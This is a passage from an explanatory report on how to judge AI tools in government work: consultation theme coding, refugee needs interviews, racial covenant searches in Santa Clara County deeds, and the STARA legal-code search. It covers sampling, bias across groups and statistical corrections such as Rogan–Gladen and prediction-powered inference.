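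An agreement score calculated after themes are merged cannot show whether the merging rules were sensible. Suppose the rules combine "costs for small shops" and "higher prices for customers" into one theme called "costs". A tool and a reviewer could agree perfectly about who mentioned costs, but the minister would not learn whether people were worried about shopkeepers or shoppers.

### Which needs did the models miss?

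Even with a sensible list, a high average can hide poor results on particular themes. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 LLM configurations on 150 interviews about what refugees in a camp still needed. To protect real refugees, the researchers had an LLM write the interviews from their outlines. Two experienced coders chose the main need in each interview from nine categories, and a lead researcher settled the 5.3% of cases where they disagreed.

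The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached 0.80, the usual threshold for reliable coding, and most of their scores were too close to separate statistically. The researchers then looked more closely at the best configuration of each of the 14 underlying models that had passed.

Three of these models, Gemma 4 31B, o3 and GPT-oss-120b, all scored 93.0% overall. This score gave full credit for the main need and partial credit for another need the speaker had presented as important. Gemma was strong at recognising discrimination, but o3 and GPT-oss-120b were weak and tended to record the service a person had been denied instead. If a clinic turned someone away because of their ethnicity, for example, a weaker model would record a need for medical treatment. An aid agency might then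 send more medicine to a clinic that already had enough and was refusing to treat some patients.

Only 19 interviews tested for discrimination. The researchers rated a model strong if it got at least 18 right and weak if it got 15 or fewer, so a difference of three interviews could separate the two ratings. The patterns across many models are firmer evidence. Thirteen of the 14 models had particular trouble with physical safety, 11 with income, and ten with water, sanitation and hygiene, but only three with medical treatment. No model was strong at recognising needs outside the listed categories, and the models tended to choose the nearest category instead. Consult had a similar weakness in the Scottish study, where it rarely used the label "Other".

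Marston and colleagues suggest that the models do worse on needs that people express indirectly. Someone who is hungry will usually mention food, but someone in danger may only describe what happened to a neighbour, perhaps because it is risky to say more. Some models also seemed to react to single words, and labelled interviews that mentioned children as being about education when they were not.

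Such errors barely affect the average if the need is uncommon. If safety were the main need in 5% of interviews and a model missed it in half of those, its overall accuracy would fall by only 2.5 percentage points.

Real interviews may be harder to analyse than the ones in this test, which were all in English and did not include the dialects and translation errors common in humanitarian work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interviews and was also one of the models tested. KoboToolbox, which ran the study, is not neutral either, since it develops AI coding features for its own data collection platform.

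The researchers recommend matching the amount of human review to the theme. Spot checks might be enough for food and medical treatment, while people should systematically review interviews about safety, discrimination, income and water. But if reviewers select interviews by the model's labels, they will mostly see the safety problems that the model detected. The ones it missed will be under food or another category that seems to need little checking, so reviewers also need to read a sample from the categories in which the model appears reliable.

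### Whose views are lost?

If a tool handles indirect or unusual language badly, its errors may affect some groups of people more than others. The Incubator for AI tested for this in the DWP consultation by comparing respondents who reported a health condition or disability with those who said they had neither.

| Has a health condition or disability | F1 for Consult | Responses on which reviewers changed the themes | Responses marked "None of the above" |
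| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.819 | 27.0% | 4.41% |
| No | 0.815 | 27.6% | 4.39% |
| Preferred not to say | 0.808 | 25.8% | 5.80% |

The results for disabled and non-disabled people were almost identical. People who preferred not to say whether they were disabled were about a third more likely to make a point that was missing from the list of themes. The differences in this column are too large to be due to chance, but the Incubator considers them too small to matter in practice.

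This result is reassuring about disability, but it doesn't cover age, ethnicity or first language. The single question about disability also puts people with very different conditions in one group. Because the evaluation was non-blind, anchoring could have hidden a difference between the groups.

The Department for Transport avoided that problem by testing the CAT blind. It calculated an F1 score for each of 3,612 answers to three questions, then used a regression to test whether the scores varied with age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. Together these characteristics explained almost none of the variation. The only statistically significant differences were that Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents scored slightly higher than white respondents, by about 0.03. These differences did not appear consistently when the Department analysed each question separately.

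The test was less informative about the people most likely to be misread. Agreement scores were 0.01 lower for respondents whose main language was not English, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 0.05 lower to slightly higher. All the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they probably had reasonable English and computer skills. Only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were aged 70 or over, too few to analyse separately. The Department also tested only theme mapping, so it does not know whether the CAT is more likely to leave some groups' concerns off the list of themes.

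An earlier study did find uneven errors. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) used interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the 2,407 interviews. The researchers gave three LLMs detailed definitions and examples for 19 themes, such as religious aspirations, and compared the models' labels with the sociologists'.

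The models' errors varied with the characteristics of the person interviewed, so an analysis of how aspirations differed between groups could reach very different conclusions using the models' labels than using the sociologists'. The Department for Transport notes that a later version of the study found no consistent pattern in these errors across groups, themes and models. No single correction would therefore remove them.

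The models in that study, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, are several generations old, and they worked from machine translations. Current models may make far fewer such errors. The study still matters because it tested for a kind of bias that average accuracy can miss.

Suppose 100 tenants and 100 landlords respond to a consultation, and 40 in each group mention repairs. A tool misses the mention of repairs in ten of the tenants' responses and wrongly adds it to ten of the landlords'. It is 90% accurate for both groups, but it reports that 30% of tenants and 50% of landlords mentioned repairs, when the true figure for both is 40%.

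The Department also checked precision and recall separately, which could show whether a tool generally missed more of one group's points. But errors on one theme can offset errors on another, and neither British test reports a comparison between groups for each theme. To make that comparison, a department would need people to label a sample from each group blind. It would then compare the tool's count for each main theme with the human count.

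Ashwin and colleagues go further, arguing that it is probably better to train a small, specialised model on expert labels, since researchers need those labels anyway to find out whether an LLM is biased. Their method was more accurate and less biased than the LLMs they tested. The argument is weaker now that LLMs have improved, and training a new model for each consultation question would take many more labels than checking an LLM does.

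### Is disagreement an error or information?

Developers of consultation tools mostly treat disagreement as error. The CAT, for example, settles disagreements by majority vote, which especially improved the ranking of themes. If models make different random mistakes, a vote removes many of them. A department also has to publish one set of findings, and a report with four competing counts of the same responses would be hard to defend.

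Najera and colleagues argue for keeping the disagreement by storing each model's label with the model's name and letting a human reviewer see the alternatives. They draw on research into human labelling, including a 2022 review in which Barbara Plank argues that when people consistently read a text differently, it is a mistake to treat one reading as the truth and the others as errors. Qualitative researchers have long had several people label the same material separately before discussing it, partly because the differences reveal readings that one person would overlook.

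The better approach depends on why the models disagree. If one model records "I do not support this rule" as support, a vote will usually fix the error. If a comment makes two arguments and the models each name a different one, a vote discards one of them. The study by Najera and colleagues probably overstates how often this would happen in practice, because it allowed only one theme per comment. A tool that can assign several themes could record both arguments.

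Disagreement can also help officials decide what to read. The Department for Transport first tried to identify doubtful labels from the probabilities a model assigned to its answers, but these were very high for every answer, including those that reviewers considered wrong. The Department now suggests that disagreement between the CAT's models could identify the responses that need expert review.

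Even with the experts' list, the models disagreed in some way on 883 of the 1,260 comments on the US food rule, so reading all of those would save little time. If officials read only the comments to which the models assigned three or four different themes, or on which the models disagreed about support or opposition, they would have 266 to read, or 21%. They would skip the 617 comments that split the models between two themes, many of which may contain two real arguments.

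It is also unclear how many errors this would catch, because Najera and colleagues did not report whether the models' labels were wrong more often on the comments they disagreed on. Models can also agree on a wrong label, as nearly all the models in the humanitarian test did with needs outside the list. Officials who use disagreement to choose what to read would therefore still need to check a random sample of the responses on which the models agree.

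## How is a search judged when the AI finds what people missed?

People can reasonably disagree about which themes a consultation response raises, but some government searches leave less room for opinion. For example, when an AI searches old property deeds for clauses that bar buyers of a certain race, anyone who doubts its answer can read the deed. This should make the AI easier to evaluate, but such tools sometimes find items that the people who compiled the reference set missed. A simple comparison with that set counts each of those finds as an error.

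### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

In the first half of the twentieth century, many American property deeds contained racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying a home. The Supreme Court ruled them unenforceable in 1948 and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but the wording is still in the records. A 2021 California law requires all 58 counties to find and redact the covenants, while keeping unredacted copies.

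Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, has 84 million pages of property records. In late 2022, two employees went through 89,000 of them and found about 400 covenants. The county also began working with researchers at Stanford and Princeton on an AI system, which Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*.

A contractor had scanned the county's older deeds from microfiche years earlier, often badly. Text-recognition software converts each scanned page into text, with frequent errors such as "Causasan" for "Caucasian". A language model then decides whether the page contains a racial covenant and copies out the clause. The researchers chose Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, and trained it further on deeds that people had labelled. The model's copy of a clause doesn't always match the page exactly, so another program finds the closest passage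 and draws a box around it on the scanned image.

The old deeds don't give modern addresses, but many cite a map by its book and page number. A second language model extracts these details, and software matches them to the county surveyor's maps. This located 79% of the properties to within a few blocks, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 50 of them. County staff review each flagged deed and send it to the county's lawyers, who must approve every redaction. The lawyers had confirmed over 4,500 of roughly 7,500 flagged deeds when the researchers wrote their 2025 paper.

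The model read 5.2 million pages in six days, on computers rented for $258. The researchers estimate that one person would have needed 9.89 years and $1.4 million in wages, assuming they read a page a minute, day and night, for the minimum wage. At 2,000 working hours a year, the job would take about 43 years. The AI's figures are also incomplete, because text recognition took a further 215 hours on four specialised processors, and the $258 doesn't cover labelling, development or legal review. The saving is still very large. In the final version of the paper, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 7.2 million pages, for $356, and found about 8,600 deeds with covenants.

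### What the test pages could not show

The researchers compared five methods on 739 labelled pages that they had kept out of the training data.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword search | 0.913 | 0.971 |
| Keyword search that allows for misspellings | 0.992 | 0.898 |
| GPT-3.5 with instructions only | 0.993 | 0.771 |
| GPT-3.5 with two examples | 0.926 | 0.961 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 1.000 | 0.994 |

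Keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9% of the test pages that had no covenant, which is its false positive rate. Its precision was still high because about seven in ten test pages did contain a covenant, leaving few pages it could flag wrongly. In the archive, fewer than two deeds in 1,000 contain one. If keyword search flagged ordinary pages at the same rate, it would produce about 1.5 million false alarms in 5.2 million pages, and well under 1% of its results would be right.

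The model would probably do better than that in practice, because the test pages without covenants were unusually difficult. Some were included because an earlier version of the model had wrongly flagged them. But the calculation shows why precision on a test set rich in covenants is a poor predictor of precision in the archive.

The same applies to the fine-tuned model's perfect precision. It raised no false alarms on roughly 200 pages without covenants, but a model that wrongly flagged one page in 500 could easily pass that test. Such a model would raise about 10,000 false alarms in the archive, more than the number of deeds the researchers found.

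The recall figure has a different weakness, which comes from how the researchers chose pages to label. They picked the first 3,000 by searching for terms such as "Mongolian" and "Asiatic", which almost always indicate a covenant. They later added pages that early versions of the model had flagged and a sample of pages they had not. A keyword search or an earlier model could therefore find most of the covenants in the test set. The final model rarely misses covenants like these, but it may miss more of those with unusual wording. In a 1927 Michigan case, for example, the court accepted that a covenant against buyers who "would be injurious to the locality" excluded African Americans, although the covenant never mentioned race.

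The county's test pages also all dated from before 1940. When the researchers ran the model on the archive, it flagged some clauses from the 1970s that did the opposite of a racial covenant, banning discrimination and citing the Fair Housing Act. The training data contained nothing like them. The researchers discarded results that the model gave a probability below 75%, which removed over 90% of these errors, and filtered out clauses containing the words "fair housing".

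They then checked a random sample of 200 of the remaining results and found two errors. This puts precision in the archive at about 99%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96.4% to 99.7%. This check is better evidence than the perfect test score because the sample came from the archive itself.

The researchers have no comparable estimate of recall in the archive. They suspect that the 75% cut-off removed a few genuine covenants with unusual wording. They could have estimated recall by checking whether the model also found the 400 covenants that county employees found in 2022, but they report no such comparison. The employees found about 4.5 covenants per 1,000 pages, while the model flagged about 1.4 deeds per 1,000 pages. The gap could mean that the model missed covenants, or that the employees read deeds from the decades when covenants were most common.

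The search also covered only typewritten deeds from 1902 to 1980. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers use AI to map racial covenants within Santa Clara County* (2024) notes that the county still had to search the older handwritten deeds and everything since 1981. The 5.2 million pages searched are about 6% of the county's records.

Missing a few covenants does limited harm when the aim is redaction. The covenants have no legal force, and the law protects counties from liability for overlooking them. A false alarm mostly wastes a lawyer's time. Completeness matters more for the historical findings, because every covenant the model misses lowers the estimate of how common they were. The researchers first estimated that covenants covered one in four of the county's properties in 1950. They raised the estimate to one in three in the final version, after searching two million more pages.

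### How STARA reads a legal code

Governments also lose track of their own laws. In 1982, the US Justice Department set out to count federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers had only a rough estimate of 3,000. Stanford's RegLab, the group behind the covenants project, developed the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) for searches of this kind. In *What Is the Law?*, Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) explain how STARA works and test it on three such searches.

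Legal codes are hard to search because a provision may not make sense on its own. For example, one item in the US Code refers only to savings or costs from transferring agencies to "the Corporation", which another section defines as a development finance body. The sentence containing this item begins one level up, with a requirement that the President send Congress a reorganisation plan covering the items that follow. Someone searching for reports that the law requires would need those opening words to recognise the item as part of one.

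STARA first splits a code into its smallest numbered parts and records where each belongs in the hierarchy of titles, chapters and sections. It then groups or divides these parts into passages of about 1,000 words. It adds the headings above each passage, definitions of the terms the passage uses, relevant cross-references, and any words before or after a list that complete the list's sentences. If a definition applies to a whole chapter, STARA attaches it to every passage in that chapter that uses the term.

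The user describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter usually narrows the code to several thousand passages, though users can search everything at extra cost. A language model then checks every remaining passage against the criteria, explains its decision and extracts details such as the penalty for a crime.

The added context mainly helps the model reject irrelevant provisions. In the search for federal crimes, precision was 0.58 with the raw text and 0.76 after the researchers improved the instructions and added examples. It reached 0.96 when they supplied the missing parts of sentences, and 0.98 with headings, definitions and cross-references. Recall was at least 0.98 throughout. The model could easily find passages about penalties, but it needed context to distinguish crimes from civil offences. Even the full system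 extracted complete and correct details for only 76% of the crimes in a sample.

San Francisco used STARA to search its municipal codes and resolutions, which total nearly 16 million words, for every requirement that a city department write a report. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) puts the number at 528, of which the city could readily amend 488. After consulting departments, the City Attorney proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34. One required a report every two years on newspaper racks, which the city no longer has.

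The departments' review would have exposed many false finds, but it was less likely to reveal reports missing from the list. The announcement describes the list as complete but gives no measure of recall. As with covenants, a miss does little harm here, since an obsolete requirement would stay in the code.

### More finds than the human lists

The three test searches were for federal crimes, San Francisco's commissions and similar public bodies, and reports that federal agencies must send to Congress. People had already compiled a list for each and knew the lists were incomplete.

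| Search | On the human list | New finds | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to Congress (sections of law) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| Federal crimes (sections of law) | 1,469 | 514 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 0.94 | 1.000 |

To measure recall, the researchers counted how many items on each human list STARA also found. They reviewed the apparent misses and removed any that didn't belong on the list. To measure precision, they checked 50 randomly chosen results from each search, because comparing the results with the human list would have counted every new find as an error. For reports to Congress, even a perfect search would have scored badly that way, because most of the relevant sections were missing from the list.

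Those samples mixed new finds with items that people had already listed, so they tested the new finds less thoroughly. About a quarter of the federal crimes were new, so a sample of 50 would include about 13 of them. If 2% of all 1,983 results were wrong, there would be about 40 errors, and if these were all among the 514 new finds, 8% of the new finds would be wrong. The same calculation for commissions gives eight or nine errors, which could be as many as a quarter of the 33 new finds. Most of the new finds would be correct even in this worst case, but checking a separate sample of them would have given a direct estimate of their error rate.

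The size of the improvement also depends on whether one counts sections or reports. The House of Representatives' list contained 5,778 reports in 1,449 sections. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) says that STARA found more than 11,000 reports in 6,814 sections. That is nearly five times as many sections, but only about twice as many reports. An early version of the research paper gave a total of 2,305 federal crimes instead of 1,983 because it counted some sections more than once. The mistake didn't affect precision or recall, so neither score would have exposed it.

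People also miss things when they search legal codes by hand. Two city employees each spent about two hours looking for commissions in part of San Francisco's code. One found 21 of the 35 commissions known to be there, and the other found 30. STARA searched all the codes and resolutions in 20 minutes for $0.86 and found every known commission.

### Judging disputed items afresh

When a tool and a reference set disagree, either could be wrong. Evaluators can find out by rechecking the disputed item against the document. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale for state unemployment insurance laws.

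Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, turned tables from an annual US Department of Labor survey into questions and used the survey's findings as the reference answers. The survey takes a team of attorneys more than six months. Many of the questions asked whether a state's law contains a particular rule. If the attorneys had overlooked a rule, the reference answer was "no", and a tool that found the rule was marked wrong.

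STARA answered 1,647 such yes-or-no questions. The researchers checked the law behind the 181 "yes" answers that appeared false. In 135 cases, STARA was right and the survey had omitted the rule. For instance, the survey recorded only one ground on which California could let people keep benefits paid by mistake, but the state's law contained others, including the employer being responsible for the overpayment.

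| Measure | Against the original survey | After correcting the survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 83% | 92% |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Evaluators can't assume that a tool's extra finds are correct. One question was whether states could recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments. STARA's answer was "yes" for two states that the survey had left out. West Virginia's law allowed this, but Michigan's law only let agencies share information about food benefits.

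Reviewers need a precise question even when they have the text in front of them. Many of STARA's 44 remaining errors of reasoning involved rules that were still printed in the code but no longer applied, such as a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000. The question didn't specify whether such rules counted. Some apparent misses also came from a difference in scope, because the survey included regulations and official interpretations while STARA searched only statutes.

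The review was an imperfect test of STARA because some reviewers had helped develop it and all of them knew which answers were STARA's. They also read its explanations, which could have led them to accept a doubtful interpretation. A stronger design would mix items that only the tool found, items that only people found and some that both found, and hide where each came from. Independent lawyers would then judge them all by the same written definition. The items found by both matter because the tool and the survey can both wrongly include an item.

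The researchers also corrected STARA's score but not those of its commercial rivals, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, whose accuracy was 58% and 64%. They checked some of the rivals' disputed answers on three questions and found that five of Westlaw's 47 and three of Lexis's eight were right, compared with seven of STARA's nine. Correcting the rivals' scores too would be fairer but is unlikely to change the ranking, because the 135 corrections could raise a rival's accuracy by at most about eight percentage points, and STARA leads by at least 28.

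### Items that both sides missed

Reassessing STARA's answers raised its measured precision by 0.18 but its recall by only 0.02. Precision is easier to correct because reviewers can read the passage that comes with each "yes" answer, whereas confirming a "no" would mean searching the state's entire code. Recall rose slightly because the number of correct finds increased while the number of known misses stayed the same.

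Afane and colleagues did not recheck the questions to which both STARA and the survey answered "no". Their error counts imply roughly 800 such questions, about half the total. If both were wrong on 5% of these, there would be 40 more missed rules, and STARA's recall would fall from 0.89 to about 0.85, while its precision would stay at 0.94.

An incomplete list can still give a fair estimate of a tool's recall if the tool and the people who made the list tend to miss different things. The listed items then resemble a random sample of everything the tool should have found. The researchers who tested STARA on the three searches assume this, but acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong because both STARA and human researchers use keyword filters.

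Suppose a legal code contains 100 relevant provisions, 80 with standard wording and 20 with unusual wording. People search by keyword and list 60 of the standard ones. A tool with a similar filter finds all 80 standard provisions but none of the unusual ones. Its measured recall is 100% because it found everything on the human list, and reviewers confirm that its 20 new finds are correct. Neither check reveals that the tool missed 20 provisions and that its true recall is 80%.

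The list used to check the federal crimes search probably contains mostly crimes with conventional wording, because the people who made it looked for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". STARA's recall of 0.998 therefore shows only that it reliably finds crimes worded that way. In the unemployment test, some of its known misses occurred because its keyword filter didn't cover the wording that states used.

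Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing the tool with a list that people made in a different way, such as by reading some chapters in full. They can also run the tool on part of the code without its filter and see what else it finds. Neither method would reveal a provision that the model misclassifies and human readers overlook. To estimate how much the tool missed overall, people need to read a random sample of what it rejected, which takes a lot of reading when fewer than two deeds in 1,000 contain what they are looking for.

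## How many items must people check, and what can the sample prove?

How much people need to read depends on what they want to show. A sample of about a hundred responses will usually contain every common theme in a consultation, and a few hundred human labels can correct a percentage to within two or three points. To show that a search of millions of pages missed very little, people may have to read tens of thousands of them.

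### Has the list of themes left anything out?

The Department for Transport simulated 200,000 consultations to work out how many responses officials should read when they check the CAT's list of themes. It recorded which samples captured the themes and turned the results into a calculator. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each present in at least 5% of responses, the calculator gives a starting sample of 120 responses. Officials who read that many can be about 95% confident that every theme appears in the sample at least once.

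A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. If 5% of responses mention a theme, each response drawn has a 95% chance of not mentioning it. The chance that none of the 120 mentions it is 0.95 to the power of 120, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%. The size of the consultation hardly affects this, so a sample of 120 would be nearly as informative about 50,000 responses as about 5,000.

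The rarity of the theme matters far more, as these figures for a large consultation show.

| Share of responses that mention the theme | Chance that a sample of 120 misses it | Sample needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.2% | 59 |
| 2% | 9% | 149 |
| 1% | 30% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 89% | 2,995 |

In a consultation with 5,000 responses, a theme that appears in 1% of them was raised by 50 people. Officials would need to read about 570 responses to be 95% confident of seeing all 15 themes if each were that rare. CAT users reported taking an average of 160 minutes to review 100 responses. At that rate, reading 570 would take about 15 hours per question, compared with about three hours for a sample of 120. The Department took the 5% threshold from a research company's advice on analysing survey answers, and acknowledges that the recommended sample size is sensitive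 to it. The simulation also counted a sample as complete if it contained 95% of the themes, so a sample could miss one theme out of 20 and still pass.

Seeing a theme once may not be enough either, because a single remark can look like one person's opinion. A theme found in 5% of items appears six times on average in a sample of 120, but it has a 6% chance of appearing fewer than three times. If officials recognise a theme only after three mentions, and all 15 themes are each found in 5% of items, they have a 59% chance of overlooking at least one.

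The Department therefore treats the calculator's answer as a starting point. Officials who find themes that the CAT missed should keep reading until further responses add no new themes. The CAT has also processed every response, so a theme is lost only if both the CAT and the sample miss it.

### What does a sample with no errors show?

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen results from a tool and find no errors. If the tool's error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is three divided by the number of items checked.

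An error rate of 1% may be acceptable in a consultation, but in Santa Clara County's search for racial covenants, which covered 5.2 million pages, it would mean 52,000 errors. To bring the upper limit down to 1,000 errors, people would have to check about 15,600 pages and find no errors.

In a search for something rare, a random sample of the whole archive is also a poor use of reading time. If a tool flags 7,500 of 5.2 million pages, a sample of 300 will usually contain at most one flagged page, which is too few to show how often the tool raises false alarms. People should therefore sample the flagged and unflagged pages separately.

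The unflagged sample, which shows what the tool missed, has to be much larger. Suppose all 7,500 flagged pages are correct, and people read 300 unflagged pages without finding a covenant. There could still be about 52,000 covenants among the other unflagged pages, in which case the tool found only about one in eight. To show that it found at least 90%, people would need to read about 18,700 unflagged pages and find no covenants. Even a tool that had found 95% would fail that test about three times in four, because the sample would include at least one covenant it had missed.

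People can save effort by reading more of the pages where misses are likely, such as those the model scored just below its cut-off. Suppose a tool missed 800 covenants, and 640 of them are in a group of 50,000 such pages. A sample of 2,000 pages from this group would contain about 26 covenants, each representing 25 in the group, for an estimate of about 640, plus or minus roughly 250. This method measures misses well only in pages where people already suspect them. Even if a sample of 2,000 from the remaining five million pages contained no missed covenants, those pages could still hold up to about 7,700.

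A small number of alerts can't replace this reading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker that recognised only about a fifth of the known fault patterns in automated transactions. On one dataset it raised no alarms, so no statistical correction could recover the number of faults from its output.

### Why can a precise total be wrong?

Some labelling errors cancel out in a total, but they rarely cancel exactly. Suppose a tool assigns a theme to 10,000 of 50,000 responses, or 20%. It catches 90% of the responses that really mention the theme and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the true share is *s*, then:

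0.20 = 0.90 × *s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)

Solving this gives *s* = (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 17.6%. The theme really appears in about 8,800 responses. The tool missed about 900 of them and wrongly added about 2,100 others.

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. Researchers have mainly used such corrections in medicine, for example to estimate from an imperfect test how many people have had COVID-19. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the estimator's use with labels from language models.

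The size and direction of the distortion depend on how common the theme is. With the error rates in this example, the tool overstates how common a theme is if fewer than a third of respondents mention it, and understates it if more do. A theme that 2% of respondents mention would appear at 6.7%, more than three times its true share, while one at 50% would appear at 47.5%.

If the tool's error rates differ between themes, it can even rank the themes in the wrong order. Suppose a second theme has a true share of 19%, and the tool again catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags only 2% of the rest. It would report 18.7% for this theme, less than the 20% it reports for the theme whose true share is 17.6%.

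The CAT's blind test suggests its totals may be too high. Dividing its recall of 0.90 by its precision of 0.71 gives 1.27, so for every 100 themes that people marked, the CAT marked about 127. On the question with the lowest precision, it marked about 154. These are rough estimates, because the Department for Transport averaged precision and recall over responses. The human totals may also be too low, since for most questions a theme counted only if at least two of three crowd workers marked it.

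### What do the CAT's confidence intervals cover?

The CAT gives users a 95% confidence interval for the share of responses that mention each theme. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of responses at random from the labelled ones, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. The CAT does this 1,000 times and recalculates the share each time. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these 1,000 shares.

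For a theme assigned to 20% of 50,000 responses, the interval would be about 19.65% to 20.35%. In the example above, the true share is 17.6%, far outside that interval. Bootstrapping can't detect the problem, because every new set reuses the tool's labels, with the same kinds of errors. With 200,000 responses the interval would be half as wide, but the estimated share would still be wrong by the same amount.

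The Department states that the intervals measure sampling uncertainty, meaning how much the share would vary if a different but comparable set of people had responded. This is of limited use in a consultation, because officials want to know what the actual respondents wrote, and the CAT has processed every response. The main uncertainty is whether the CAT labelled the responses correctly, which the intervals do not measure.

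The Department nevertheless gives these intervals as one reason for making a formal check of the mapping optional. Its advice to describe in broad terms how common each view is offers better protection, because few such descriptions would change if a share fell from 20% to 17.6%. The advice would help less with a theme whose share appeared to be 6.7% but was really 2%.

An interval can include labelling error if evaluators also account for uncertainty in the tool's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether 65,704 pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and estimated the classifier's error rates from 164 labelled pairs. It varied both the error rates and the set of papers in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds, then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for classifier errors. The resulting intervals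 therefore include the uncertainty from estimating error rates on only 164 pairs.

### How can a labelled sample correct the total?

To use the Rogan–Gladen formula, a department must estimate two error rates, and a small mistake in one estimate can change the result much more than the same mistake in the other. If the tool in the example wrongly flagged 4% of the responses that were not true cases, instead of 5%, the corrected share would rise by one percentage point, to 18.6%. If it caught 89% of true cases instead of 90%, the share would rise by only 0.2 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore proposes adjusting which kinds of items people label to make the final interval as narrow as possible.

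The formula works badly for weak tools. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a tool catches 50% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, the denominator is 0.20, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by five.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids estimating the two rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) as a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. For estimating a simple share, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

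The method starts from a fact about averages. Write 1 for a response that mentions the theme and 0 for one that doesn't. Across the whole consultation:

average human label = average AI label + average of (human label − AI label)

The department knows the first term on the right, because the AI has labelled every response. It can estimate the second from a random sample that people have also labelled.

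Suppose people label 500 of the 50,000 responses, and the sample happens to mirror the whole collection. The AI marks the theme in 100 of the 500 responses and people mark it in 88. Both mark it in 79, so the AI has missed nine and wrongly added 21. The average difference is (9 − 21) ÷ 500, or −2.4 percentage points. Adding this to the AI's figure of 20% gives 17.6%.

People could also ignore the AI and report the 88 of 500 responses that they marked themselves, which is 17.6% too. The advantage of PPI is a smaller margin of error. The human labels vary a lot, with 88 ones and 412 zeros, so another random sample could easily give a different share. The differences between human and AI labels vary less, because 470 of the 500 are zero. The 95% margin for PPI is:

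1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ 500 + variance of the AI labels ÷ 49,500)

The variance of the differences is about 0.058 and that of the AI labels is 0.16, which gives a margin of 2.1 percentage points. For the human labels alone, the variance is about 0.145 and the margin is 3.3 points. The table compares the methods for the same 500 labels.

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin, in percentage points | Labels needed for this margin without AI |
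| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI labels alone | 20.0% | 0.35, ignoring labelling error | Not comparable |
| Human labels alone | 17.6% | 3.3 | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 17.6% | 2.5 | About 930 |
| PPI | 17.6% | 2.1 | About 1,200 |
| PPI++ | 17.6% | 2.0 | About 1,400 |

The order of the three corrections in the table matches theory. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller margin than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and show that PPI++, a refined version of PPI, makes the best possible use of yes-or-no labels.

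PPI++ matters most for rare themes. Suppose a theme's true share is 2% and the tool has the same error rates as before. Most of its labels for this theme would be false alarms, so the differences between human and AI labels would vary more than the human labels do. With 500 human labels, PPI's margin would be about 1.9 points, worse than the 1.2 points from using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the AI labels, where zero ignores them and one is ordinary PPI. Here the best weight is about 0.26, and the margin falls to 1.1 points.

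AI labels save more work in some studies than in others. Angelopoulos and colleagues used predictions from satellite images to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They needed 21 field-checked plots to establish that deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the predictions. In a study of health insurance, the number of observations needed fell only from 6,653 to 5,569. In every application, treating the predictions as correct gave a narrow interval that missed the true value.

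For a consultation, people can use the same 500 responses to check every theme under one question, but each question needs its own sample. A margin of two percentage points is too wide to rank themes that are one point apart. Halving the margin would take about four times as many labels.

### What if people sample some responses more heavily?

Basic PPI gives every response the same chance of selection. *Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) lets people read more of the responses that are likely to contain errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues designed it for social scientists who use language models to label large collections of documents (*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, 2023).

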